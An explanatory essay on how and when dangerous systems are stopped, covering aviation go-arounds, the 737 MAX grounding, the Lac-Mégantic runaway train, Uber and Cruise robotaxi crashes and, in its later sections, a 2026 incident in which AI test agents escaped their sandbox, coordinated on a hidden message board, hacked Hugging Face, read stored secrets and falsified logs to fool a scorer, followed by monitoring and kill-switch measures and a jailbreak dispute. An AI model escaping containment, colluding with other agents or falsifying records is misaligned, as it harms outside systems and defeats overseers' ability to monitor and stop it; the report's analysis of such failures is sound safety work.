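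The survey cannot show how much each factor mattered. The events were about three years old on average, and pilots who had gone around may have remembered the danger as greater because they had acted on it. Some of those who landed had also faced less risk. They had clear weather more often and wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) less often. But many who landed later regretted it, which suggests that they did not simply think the rule was wrong.

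Most of the landings had gone normally. A pilot who continues an unstable approach and lands safely has little reason to act differently next time, and the airline may never learn of it. Many airlines' monitoring programmes flagged an approach only if it broke more than one limit, although breaking one was usually enough to require a go-around. In a separate survey of 128 airline managers, the 34 who estimated the industry's compliance rate put it at 20% on average. Higher compliance is possible, since a couple of airlines told the project that their rates were close to 100%.

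The potential benefit of going around is large but uncertain. Blajev and Curtis estimated that it could prevent 54% of all accidents. They multiplied the share of accidents that happen during approach and landing (65%) by the share of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, that a go-around could have avoided (83%). But not every approach and landing accident is a runway excursion, so the 83% may not apply to all of them. Go-arounds also carry risks. Crews report that about one in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding an aircraft limit, so going around from every slightly unstable approach could add danger in some cases.

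They mainly proposed making the limits more realistic and enforcing them more consistently. Airlines would set targets for compliance and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. Crews could relax some limits in good conditions, but only if company rules allowed it and they agreed on it before the descent. For example, a crew normally required to touch down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway might be allowed ten seconds if the runway is long and dry. Agreeing on this in advance makes it harder for a crew to stretch the limit when they are close to landing.

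Blajev and Curtis thought that automatic alerts for unstable approaches might be the most effective single measure, because a junior pilot would no longer have to challenge a captain's judgement. They also recommended spoken calls on every approach, so that a missing call would be a warning, as with a keep-alive signal. In November 2017 the Flight Safety Foundation (2017) proposed international standards that would require airlines to track go-around compliance and would recommend targets for it.

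### The take-off decision speed

Pilots can abandon a landing and go around until they deploy the thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust to slow the aircraft on the runway. After that, they must stop. During take-off, the crew can stop until the aircraft passes a certain speed, after which they must fly.

This decision speed, called V1, is the highest speed at which the crew can begin to reject the take-off and still stop on the runway. They calculate it before each flight from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. If an engine fails above V1, they continue, because the aircraft can climb without that engine but may no longer have room to stop.

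The margin shrinks quickly because braking distance grows with the square of speed. An aircraft that slows by 3 metres per second every second needs about 860 metres to stop from 140 knots and about 990 metres from 150. Reaching the higher speed also uses more runway, and each second of hesitation uses another 70 metres or more. Crews therefore usually reject a take-off for minor faults only at low speed. As they approach V1, they stop only for serious ones, such as a fire or an engine failure.

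On Lion Air 610, an automatic voice called V1, the speed above which the crew could no longer safely abandon the takeoff, when the captain's display showed 140 knots. The stick shaker, the crew's first sign of the fault, started about three seconds later. The flight data recorder had already recorded the 21-degree difference between the sensors at about 80 knots, when stopping would have been easy. But this aircraft lacked the disagreement warning, which even if working would have appeared only after the aircraft was airborne.

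### Grounding the fleet

Regulators could stop the MAX more safely than its pilots could, because a parked aircraft is in a safe state. The regulators also had clear authority to stop it. Perez points out that US law does not yet provide such authority for AI systems.

After the first crash, the FAA relied on its warning to pilots while Boeing rewrote the software. An internal FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix. The agency let the plane keep flying because it expected crews to use the cutout switches until the software was fixed.

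China grounded its MAX fleet on 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian crash, citing similarities between the two accidents. Europe followed on 12 March. The same day, the FAA said it had found no basis for grounding the aircraft. It reversed that position on 13 March, after evidence from the crash site and more precise satellite tracking strengthened the link with Lion Air 610. China had acted on the resemblance between the accidents, while the FAA waited for data connecting them. No MAX crashed in the two days between their decisions, but the aircraft had already stayed in service for the four months between the accidents.

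The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to Flightradar24. The FAA lifted its order in November 2020, but only for aircraft that had received specified corrections. Boeing had announced the main changes to MCAS in 2019. Both sensors now had to agree before MCAS could act, it could activate only once in response to a false reading, and pilots could always overpower it with the control column. Requiring sensors to agree usually leads to more missed activations, but this was acceptable here because European regulators found in flight tests that the aircraft remained stable without MCAS.

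The FAA also required a working sensor disagreement warning, greater separation of the wiring to the trim motor, revised checklists and simulator training for pilots. Airlines had to test the sensors and make a check flight in each aircraft before it carried passengers again. Europe let the MAX fly again in January 2021 and added a procedure for silencing a false stick shaker. China approved the modifications in December 2021, but its airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

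## When stopping does harm: a runaway oil train and driverless cars

An airline can park a grounded 737 MAX for months without endangering anyone, but a stopped train or car can still do harm. A train on a slope needs something to hold it in place, and a car that stops in a street may block an ambulance or come to rest on top of a person. The EU AI Act requires a stop that brings a system to a halt "in a safe state", but Perez points out that such rules rarely specify what counts as safe.

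Railway instructions in Canada left a similar gap. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec followed those instructions when they shut down a burning locomotive. An hour later, the oil train behind it began to roll downhill towards the town of Lac-Mégantic, where 47 people died.

### What held the train at Nantes

A locomotive engineer working alone had parked the train for the night at Nantes, on a slope of just under 1% about 7 miles (12 km) from the town. The train had five locomotives and 72 tank cars carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil. The Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway routinely left trains there.

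The train's automatic brakes, which work on every vehicle, and its independent brakes, which work only on the locomotives, both relied on compressed air. Air slowly leaks out of both systems, and a compressor on a running locomotive replaces it. Hand brakes need no air. A worker tightens each one by turning a wheel, and it then holds mechanically, so the hand brakes alone should be able to hold a parked train.

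The engineer tightened seven hand brakes, although the railway's chart called for at least nine on a train of that length. He then released the automatic brakes to test whether the hand brakes would hold, but left the independent brakes on. The train did not move, so he considered it secure. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*, holding the train took about 146,700 pounds of braking force; the hand brakes supplied 48,600 pounds, a third of that, and the independent brakes supplied 215,500.

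The engineer had shut down four of the locomotives and left only the lead one running. It was smoking heavily because of a poor engine repair months earlier, and it caught fire soon after he left for his hotel.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:49:37 | The train stops at Nantes |
| 23:03:48 | The engineer releases the automatic brakes and leaves the independent brakes on |
| 23:40 | A caller reports the fire |
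| 23:58:42 | Firefighters shut down the lead locomotive |
| 00:05:55 | Pressure in the brake pipe starts to fall by about 1 psi (pound per square inch) a minute |
| 00:13:55 | Pressure in the locomotives' brake cylinders starts to fall at the same rate |
| 00:58:21 | The train begins to roll |
| 01:15:30 | It reaches 65 mph (105 km/h), and cars start to derail a second later |

The firefighters put out the fire by cutting off the fuel, then switched off the electrical breakers in the cab to keep it from reigniting. Railway instructions called for both steps, but shutting down the engine also stopped the compressor that kept the brakes pressurized. By 00:58 the pressure in the brake cylinders had fallen from 69 psi to 27, and the independent brakes supplied only 97,400 pounds of braking force. The hand brakes brought the total to 146,000 pounds, just short of what was needed to hold the train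 on the slope.

Nobody at the scene seems to have known that the brakes depended on the engine. The railway could not reach an employee who knew locomotives, so it sent a track foreman who had never operated one. The traffic controller, who had secured trains at Nantes himself, knew that no engine was running but assumed that the engineer had applied enough hand brakes. The railway did not call the engineer back, because his compulsory rest would then have delayed the morning departure.

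There was enough time to secure the train. Starting another locomotive would have kept up the air pressure. Applying more hand brakes would also have worked. In a test by the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, applying 18 took only eight minutes longer than applying seven. The investigators calculated that the train had needed between 12 and 26 hand brakes, depending on which vehicles they were on, how hard the engineer tightened them and whether the automatic brakes were on.

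Earlier trains had stayed put at Nantes because a locomotive was always running. Other engineers at the railway also left the independent brakes on when they secured trains, so each uneventful night made a few hand brakes seem like enough.

### Why the train did not brake automatically

The automatic brakes are supposed to apply when the pipe loses air, but the valves on the cars respond to how quickly the pressure falls, not how far. Pressure fluctuates slightly in normal running, and more sensitive valves would keep braking the train for no reason. But valves designed to ignore these fluctuations can also miss a slow leak. The valves needed a drop of about 3 psi a minute, and the leak at Nantes averaged about 1 psi a minute. When investigators drained the pipe of a test car from 90 psi to 10 over 75 minutes, its brakes never engaged. If the automatic brakes had applied at Nantes, they would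 probably have held the train until morning.

Switching off the breakers should also have applied the brakes. The lead locomotive had a device to check that the driver was alert, and cutting the power to such a device usually applies the brakes. But a previous owner had wired this one directly to the battery, so it still had power after the firefighters switched off the breakers. Investigators tested eight of the railway's locomotives and found that switching off the breakers failed to apply the brakes on five of them. No rule required the brakes to apply in that situation, so workshop inspections did not check whether they did.

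Two of the other locomotives could restart themselves when brake pressure fell, but the engineer had shut them down by hand, which disabled the automatic restart. He did not know that the railway wanted them left running. The railway also did not allow crews to leave the automatic brakes on after testing the hand brakes, although this would probably have kept the train in place.

Railways can also use a clamp that connects the rail to the train's brake hose. If the train moves, the hose pulls loose and the sudden loss of air applies the emergency brakes. The clamp might still have failed at Nantes, because pressure below 40 psi cannot reliably trigger those brakes and the brake pipe had fallen to 32 psi when the train began to roll. Wheel chocks work without air, as do derails, which are track devices that force runaway vehicles off the rails. The siding next to the train had a derail, but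 the railway was using the siding to store other cars.

The shutdown instructions made the burning locomotive safe by cutting its fuel and electricity, but they did not make the train attached to it safe. They could have required somebody to start another engine, or to test whether the hand brakes alone would hold the train, before everyone left. The locomotives were still not secure after they broke away and stopped on an uphill stretch beyond the derailment. About 90 minutes later, as their hot brakes cooled and loosened, some of them rolled back towards the town centre and hit the others.

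### Uber's one-second delay

Uber did not want its self-driving test cars to brake hard for hazards that were not there, since sudden braking can cause a rear-end crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving these cars in self-driving mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit Uber's car from behind, though it is unclear how many followed sudden braking.

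On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars, a modified Volvo XC90, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use them to predict that she would enter the car's lane.

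| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; the software plans to steer around it |
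| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds, and the software plans to slow the car gradually |

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for braking that built up faster than the software allowed. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second. This gave it time to check that the hazard was real and look for a way around it, and gave the operator in the driver's seat time to take over. After that second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

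The car covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds. Police found that it could stop from its speed of 43 mph in about 21 metres on that road. By a rough calculation, immediate full braking would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 14, assuming the brakes took a fifth of a second to engage. If only the one-second delay had been removed, the car would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 mph, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up.

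The car lost more time earlier, while the software kept reclassifying her. According to Fortune (2019), Uber said its revised software would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

Volvo's own emergency braking could detect pedestrians too, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies told investigators that this was because the radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret each other's signals, and because the car's brake module could not prioritize between commands from two systems. In Volvo's simulations of 20 versions of the crash, its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but in a British research centre's track test with a dummy, the car also either avoided the collision or slowed significantly.

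Uber relied on the operator to act in an emergency, but its software did not alert her when the one-second delay began. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. But people who supervise a mostly reliable machine tend to stop paying attention, so handing control to an operator does not by itself put the car in a safe state.

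Uber later changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also phased out the delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the force of an unavoidable collision.

### Cruise's movement after the stop

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran taxis in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat, so its software had to handle the first moments after a collision on its own. The industry calls the state the software should bring the car to a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the term means only a stable stop, which is not necessarily the least risky option.

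After a collision, Cruise's cars could either pull over out of traffic or stay where they were. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the software chose between these based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the light and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped less than two seconds later with her underneath. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and about a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off again to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). It stopped again only because her body impeded a wheel and the software treated the resulting wheel slip as a fault. Otherwise it might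 have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car had also misjudged its position and was already in the lane next to the kerb, so there was little reason for it to move.

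Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them. When the software cannot tell what the car has hit, staying still is the better default, because moving can drag or crush somebody, while an unnecessary stop only blocks a lane for a few minutes.

Cruise kept its driverless fleet on the road for about three weeks after the accident, and its chief executive called the accident extremely rare. A report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) released, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October. Staff tried to show the full video, but connection problems interfered in several meetings, and nobody pointed out the dragging. The report did not find that staff had meant to mislead regulators.

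California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledged that one of the stated reasons was its failure to disclose the dragging. The department had clear authority to stop the cars, but it depended on Cruise for much of the evidence and said it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet on 26 October and filed a recall of 950 vehicles on 7 November. It said its updated software would have kept the car stationary after the collision. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, had also been looking into two crashes involving pedestrians and two reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

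### Driverless cars that block the road

Staying still can also do harm. Before the October accident, Cruise's cars had repeatedly obstructed traffic and emergency crews in San Francisco. In August 2023, a long line of them blocked streets in the North Beach district. Koopman suggests that criticism of such incidents may have encouraged Cruise to design its cars to clear the road quickly after a collision.

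On 20 December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service. The company said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before proceeding. So many lights were out that these requests created a backlog.

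Stopping to wait for confirmation is sensible for a single car, but a power cut affects many cars at once, and they all depend on the same remote staff. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises requests to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after ten minutes 200 cars are waiting in the road. The company therefore has to plan for the whole fleet needing help at once, either with more staff or with a fallback that does not require them, such as parking at the nearest free kerb.

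A designer could account for both the Cruise accident and the power cut by making the rule depend on whether the car has hit something. After any collision, as in the Cruise case, the car would stay still until a person had checked around and under it, and otherwise, as in the power cut, it would clear the road if it could. This rule would have kept the Cruise car still, because its software correctly detected a collision and went wrong only in classifying the type. The rule would also leave cars standing in traffic after minor scrapes, possibly on a level crossing, so remote staff would need to respond within seconds and have the authority to move them.

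## OpenAI's test agents and the attack on Hugging Face in 2026

Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the collision in San Francisco, but OpenAI's staff took 22 days to begin stopping test runs after a security alert about the AI agents being tested. During that time, in July 2026, agents left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

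The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, though the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible. They were apparently trying to cheat on the test rather than to avoid being switched off, the behavior that experiments on shutdown resistance examine.

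### The dated record

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that dates the main events. Clock times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | One team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Responders investigate an alert, and on-call staff advise that stopping the test run is not required |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over a shared service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
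| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
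| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion and blocks new ExploitGym runs |
| 23 July | By this date, staff have reported the research model's whole family shut down |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | Staff find and shut down another model from the same family |

The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, as did most of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI does not say whether staffing played a part. After the attack, Hugging Face changed its own alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

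### The June alert and the July restart

The alert on 27 June was about scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were leaving one another messages on a shared service meant to supply software packages. OpenAI does not say why the on-call staff let the run continue. Because the run was a hacking test, the scanning may have looked like normal test activity, much as the operators at La Porte attributed their high-pressure alarms to a familiar problem.

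The responders did not know that agents had gained administrator access to the shared service the evening before, which nobody discovered until 5 July. They may also not have known what the other team had seen in late May. OpenAI had no settled list of agent behaviours that called for a halt, and was still developing one two months later.

Late on 4 July, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. Responders investigating the crash found the administrator-level intrusion, and OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July. OpenAI had a rebuilt version running at 01:16 on 6 July, with the known weakness blocked. It restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

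OpenAI had repaired the service by rebuilding it, which erased the agents' messages but did not change the research model's weights. The agents' behaviour also came from that model, which OpenAI had trained while the message board and the unauthorised internet access were available. The company later found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common during one of the training runs.

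The leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, although a team had seen it in late May and responders had noted it again on 27 June. If they had, they might have asked, before allowing more tests, why agents in separate tests were cooperating. OpenAI restarted after two days with only part of the explanation, whereas the post-Salem rule for American reactors would have required that analysis before a restart.

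Stopping the run on 27 June would probably not have prevented the attack by itself, because the runs that attacked Hugging Face began after the restart on 7 July. A longer halt in July would have had a better chance, and acting in May might have done more still. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, dates the start of training for a "highly persistent" model, apparently the one behind most of the attack, to 11 June, roughly two weeks after the first sighting. If OpenAI had closed the message board by then, the model could not have learned to use it, though it might have learned something similar elsewhere.

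OpenAI accepts some of this. It wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its public summary, published the same day, that they "should have".

### What Hugging Face could and could not stop

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because its monitoring system, which uses an AI model to sort security signals, linked several of them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) dates the detection only to "earlier this week", which suggests around 13 July, about two days after agents first extracted data from the company's servers. Hugging Face closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials.

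These steps could shut the agents out of Hugging Face but could not halt them, because the agents were running on OpenAI's computers. Hugging Face could not ask the operator to stop them either, because it did not know who the operator was. It thought the attacker might be using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or a freely downloadable one. The managers of Claymore and Tartan could have shut down their own platforms but were waiting for word about Piper Alpha, whereas Hugging Face knew how serious the attack was but had no way to reach its source.

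Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. By then Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face's disclosure described a swarm of AI agents that seemed to be built on a tool for security research. OpenAI had been running such agents all week and had dealt with a break-in by some of them twelve days earlier, yet nobody there seems to have linked the attack to OpenAI's own agents.

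### From the alert to the last running copy

The alert on 19 July came eleven and a half days after the agents had regained internet access, and almost eight days after they first ran commands on a Hugging Face server. It was triggered by agents attacking OpenAI's own network. Without that, OpenAI might have taken even longer to find out about the attack on Hugging Face.

Staff needed another 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the runs. The alert showed unusual activity by certain internal accounts, and responders had to work out that an evaluation was causing it. They also had no tool for halting every evaluation of a given type at once, though OpenAI has since started to build one. During the investigation, the agents kept gaining access. At 14:43 the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Such access makes an emergency stop less reliable,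 because the system it is meant to halt may be able to interfere with the monitoring that triggers it. By 16:00 the agents had full control of one of the underlying machines.

Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after a break-in, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) announced the next day that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The alert was internal, but OpenAI needed the exchange with Hugging Face to learn where the agents had been. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took a week to realise what had happened, and that Hugging Face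 had contacted the FBI by then.

After the test runs ended, the model was still available for other work. By 23 July staff had reported that everything using the model's family was shut down and that they had locked away the weights. But two days later OpenAI stopped "all training and inference" (inference is running a trained model) related to the research model and its derivatives. OpenAI does not explain what had still been running. On 28 July it told the public that the model was deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers. The next day staff found one more checkpoint, a version of a model saved during training, still in light use.

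That was ten days after the first runs were stopped and six days after the family was supposedly shut down. OpenAI does not connect this last checkpoint with any harm. The staff evidently lacked a complete list of the copies and where they were running, so nobody could be sure that the shutdown was finished.

### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Three of their researchers spent six days at the company. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written jointly with Redwood Research, came out on the same day as OpenAI's own report.

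The outside report can confirm little about OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI limited the report to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own investigation process and planned remedies. Nearly all the agent records the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it was published and did not try to verify it. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the advice of 27 June, the decision to restart and the response on 19 July, although it had little reason to invent details that embarrass it.

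The outside report is more informative about the scale of what went unnoticed. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. More than 50 agents found the main message board within a few hours of its first message. The messages and files passed through a service on OpenAI's network. The company had taken that service offline and rebuilt it only days before because of the same kind of activity.

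OpenAI credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack, but Redwood Research and METR found that many agent runs had ended by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators they could identify. The researchers do not know why so many ended at once. Figures from Hugging Face's later timeline, reproduced in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, fit this account. Recorded actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 the next day and 1,130 on 13 July. Hugging Face's defences certainly ended the agents' access, but the attack had probably already weakened considerably because runs had finished without anyone deciding to halt them.

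Some agents worked out how to make their logs show a different command from the one they had run, which bears on whether staff can trust the records behind an alert. METR found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the records it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors read. Both may be right if the monitors use a separate record. As far as either group could tell, the falsifications were aimed mainly at the automated scorer rather than at people. An agent could presumably try the same technique to hide its actions from monitors.

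### The new rules and which of them are in force

OpenAI's main change was to monitor its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, along with the actions it takes. It already did this for many training runs and most internal coding work, but not for the evaluations in this incident. Under the new procedure, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a problem. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams at once. If these teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

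This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody had found enough reason to stop it. If the rule had applied to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, staff would have had until 12:33 to pause the activity, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. But staff would first have had to work out what to pause, which took them much of the afternoon.

Several of the other measures were still plans when OpenAI described them. The technical report lists them under the heading "Changes made", but the text beneath often uses "is developing" or "will". This was the position in early September 2026:

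| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools | Required |
| Alert within 30 minutes | In use, as a target |
| Pause unless staff identify a false alarm within a further 30 minutes | In use for the most serious alerts |
| Automatic termination if nobody answers an alert | In development |
| A tool to halt all evaluations of a given type | In development |
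| Clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart | Being drawn up |
| Two-week training pause | Ended |

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes the pause after a serious alert as required, but OpenAI used the slightly weaker word "expected". In September, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* still described fully automatic shutdown as a goal. OpenAI had gone further for customers, announcing in *Path to Astra* (2026) that monitors on Astra, its next major model, would automatically stop activity that might be unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may then be asked to review the action before the task continues, while a task running through another company's software stops. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

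Until automatic termination exists for internal research, the procedure depends on somebody answering the alert and, which is harder, recognising the danger. The responders on 27 June answered and correctly identified the source of the activity, but they considered the behaviour acceptable in a hacking test, so they might have called the alert a false alarm even under the new rule. The procedure therefore depends heavily on the planned list of behaviours that must lead to a stop. The list is to include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised cooperation between agents.

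OpenAI calculates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which would have been ample time under the 30-minute rule. But the company had tuned the monitors on this incident, so the test is weaker evidence of how they would perform on an unfamiliar one. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published less favorable results for its own monitoring, according to Axios. In ten trials on 40 simulated attacks designed to test them, its monitors caught only eight of the attacks every time and never caught 20 others.

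Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20% of what is used to run the monitored models. OpenAI has not published a false alarm rate, which will matter a great deal to researchers whose experiments stop whenever the on-call staff are unsure.

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. Right after the incident, the company had also halted work on its research computers in which advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let projects resume one at a time. The attack was only part of the reason for the training pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI had first announced a pause in some work because of Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI kept its largest training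 run on hold for longer, until 28 August, two days after it published the technical report. Some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September.

### Anthropic's automatic block

Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes part of Anthropic's response, a classifier (a program that sorts behaviour into categories) that checks whether a model is trying to escape a test environment or has unexpectedly got onto the internet. It automatically blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. In OpenAI's internal tests, a person still had to decide whether to stop the task.

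The block works without anyone having to answer an alert, but only if the classifier detects the attempt. Anthropic also used automated monitors to search the records of its recent internal evaluations for unnoticed escapes. It found no cases of a model breaking out to reach outside systems in the tests run inside its own isolation tools. Models had exploited various mistakes in the setup of the test environments, but had not compromised anything outside them. The break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed all came from testing by Irregular, an AI security firm, according to SecurityWeek.

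## Who may order an AI system stopped: the Fable 5 withdrawal and the kill switch bills

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided when to stop their own tests. But on 12 June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The United States had no law written for stopping an AI system, and the government relied on its powers over exports.

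### The withdrawal on 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

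Two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

| Date and time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
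| 11 June, evening | Amazon reports the jailbreak to officials |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, by their account |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, by an Anthropic source's account |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the written order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
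| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The report of a 90-minute deadline comes from one anonymous source. The deadline would have expired at 2:30 p.m., nearly three hours before the letter arrived. Anthropic evidently did not act on the phone call, but it complied with the letter in less than five hours.

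Cutting everyone off was technically simple, because the model ran only on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. Blocking only the people the order covered would have been much harder. The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company would have had to check every user's nationality, and it might also have had to lock out some of the researchers who could fix the problem.

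The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warned that businesses could lose a service even if all their staff were American. Software that switched automatically to Anthropic's latest model was especially exposed. Customers could fall back on older models such as Claude Opus 4.8, which the order left available.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

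David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's account, saying that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also reports Anthropic's account, that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only a few minor flaws that were already known.

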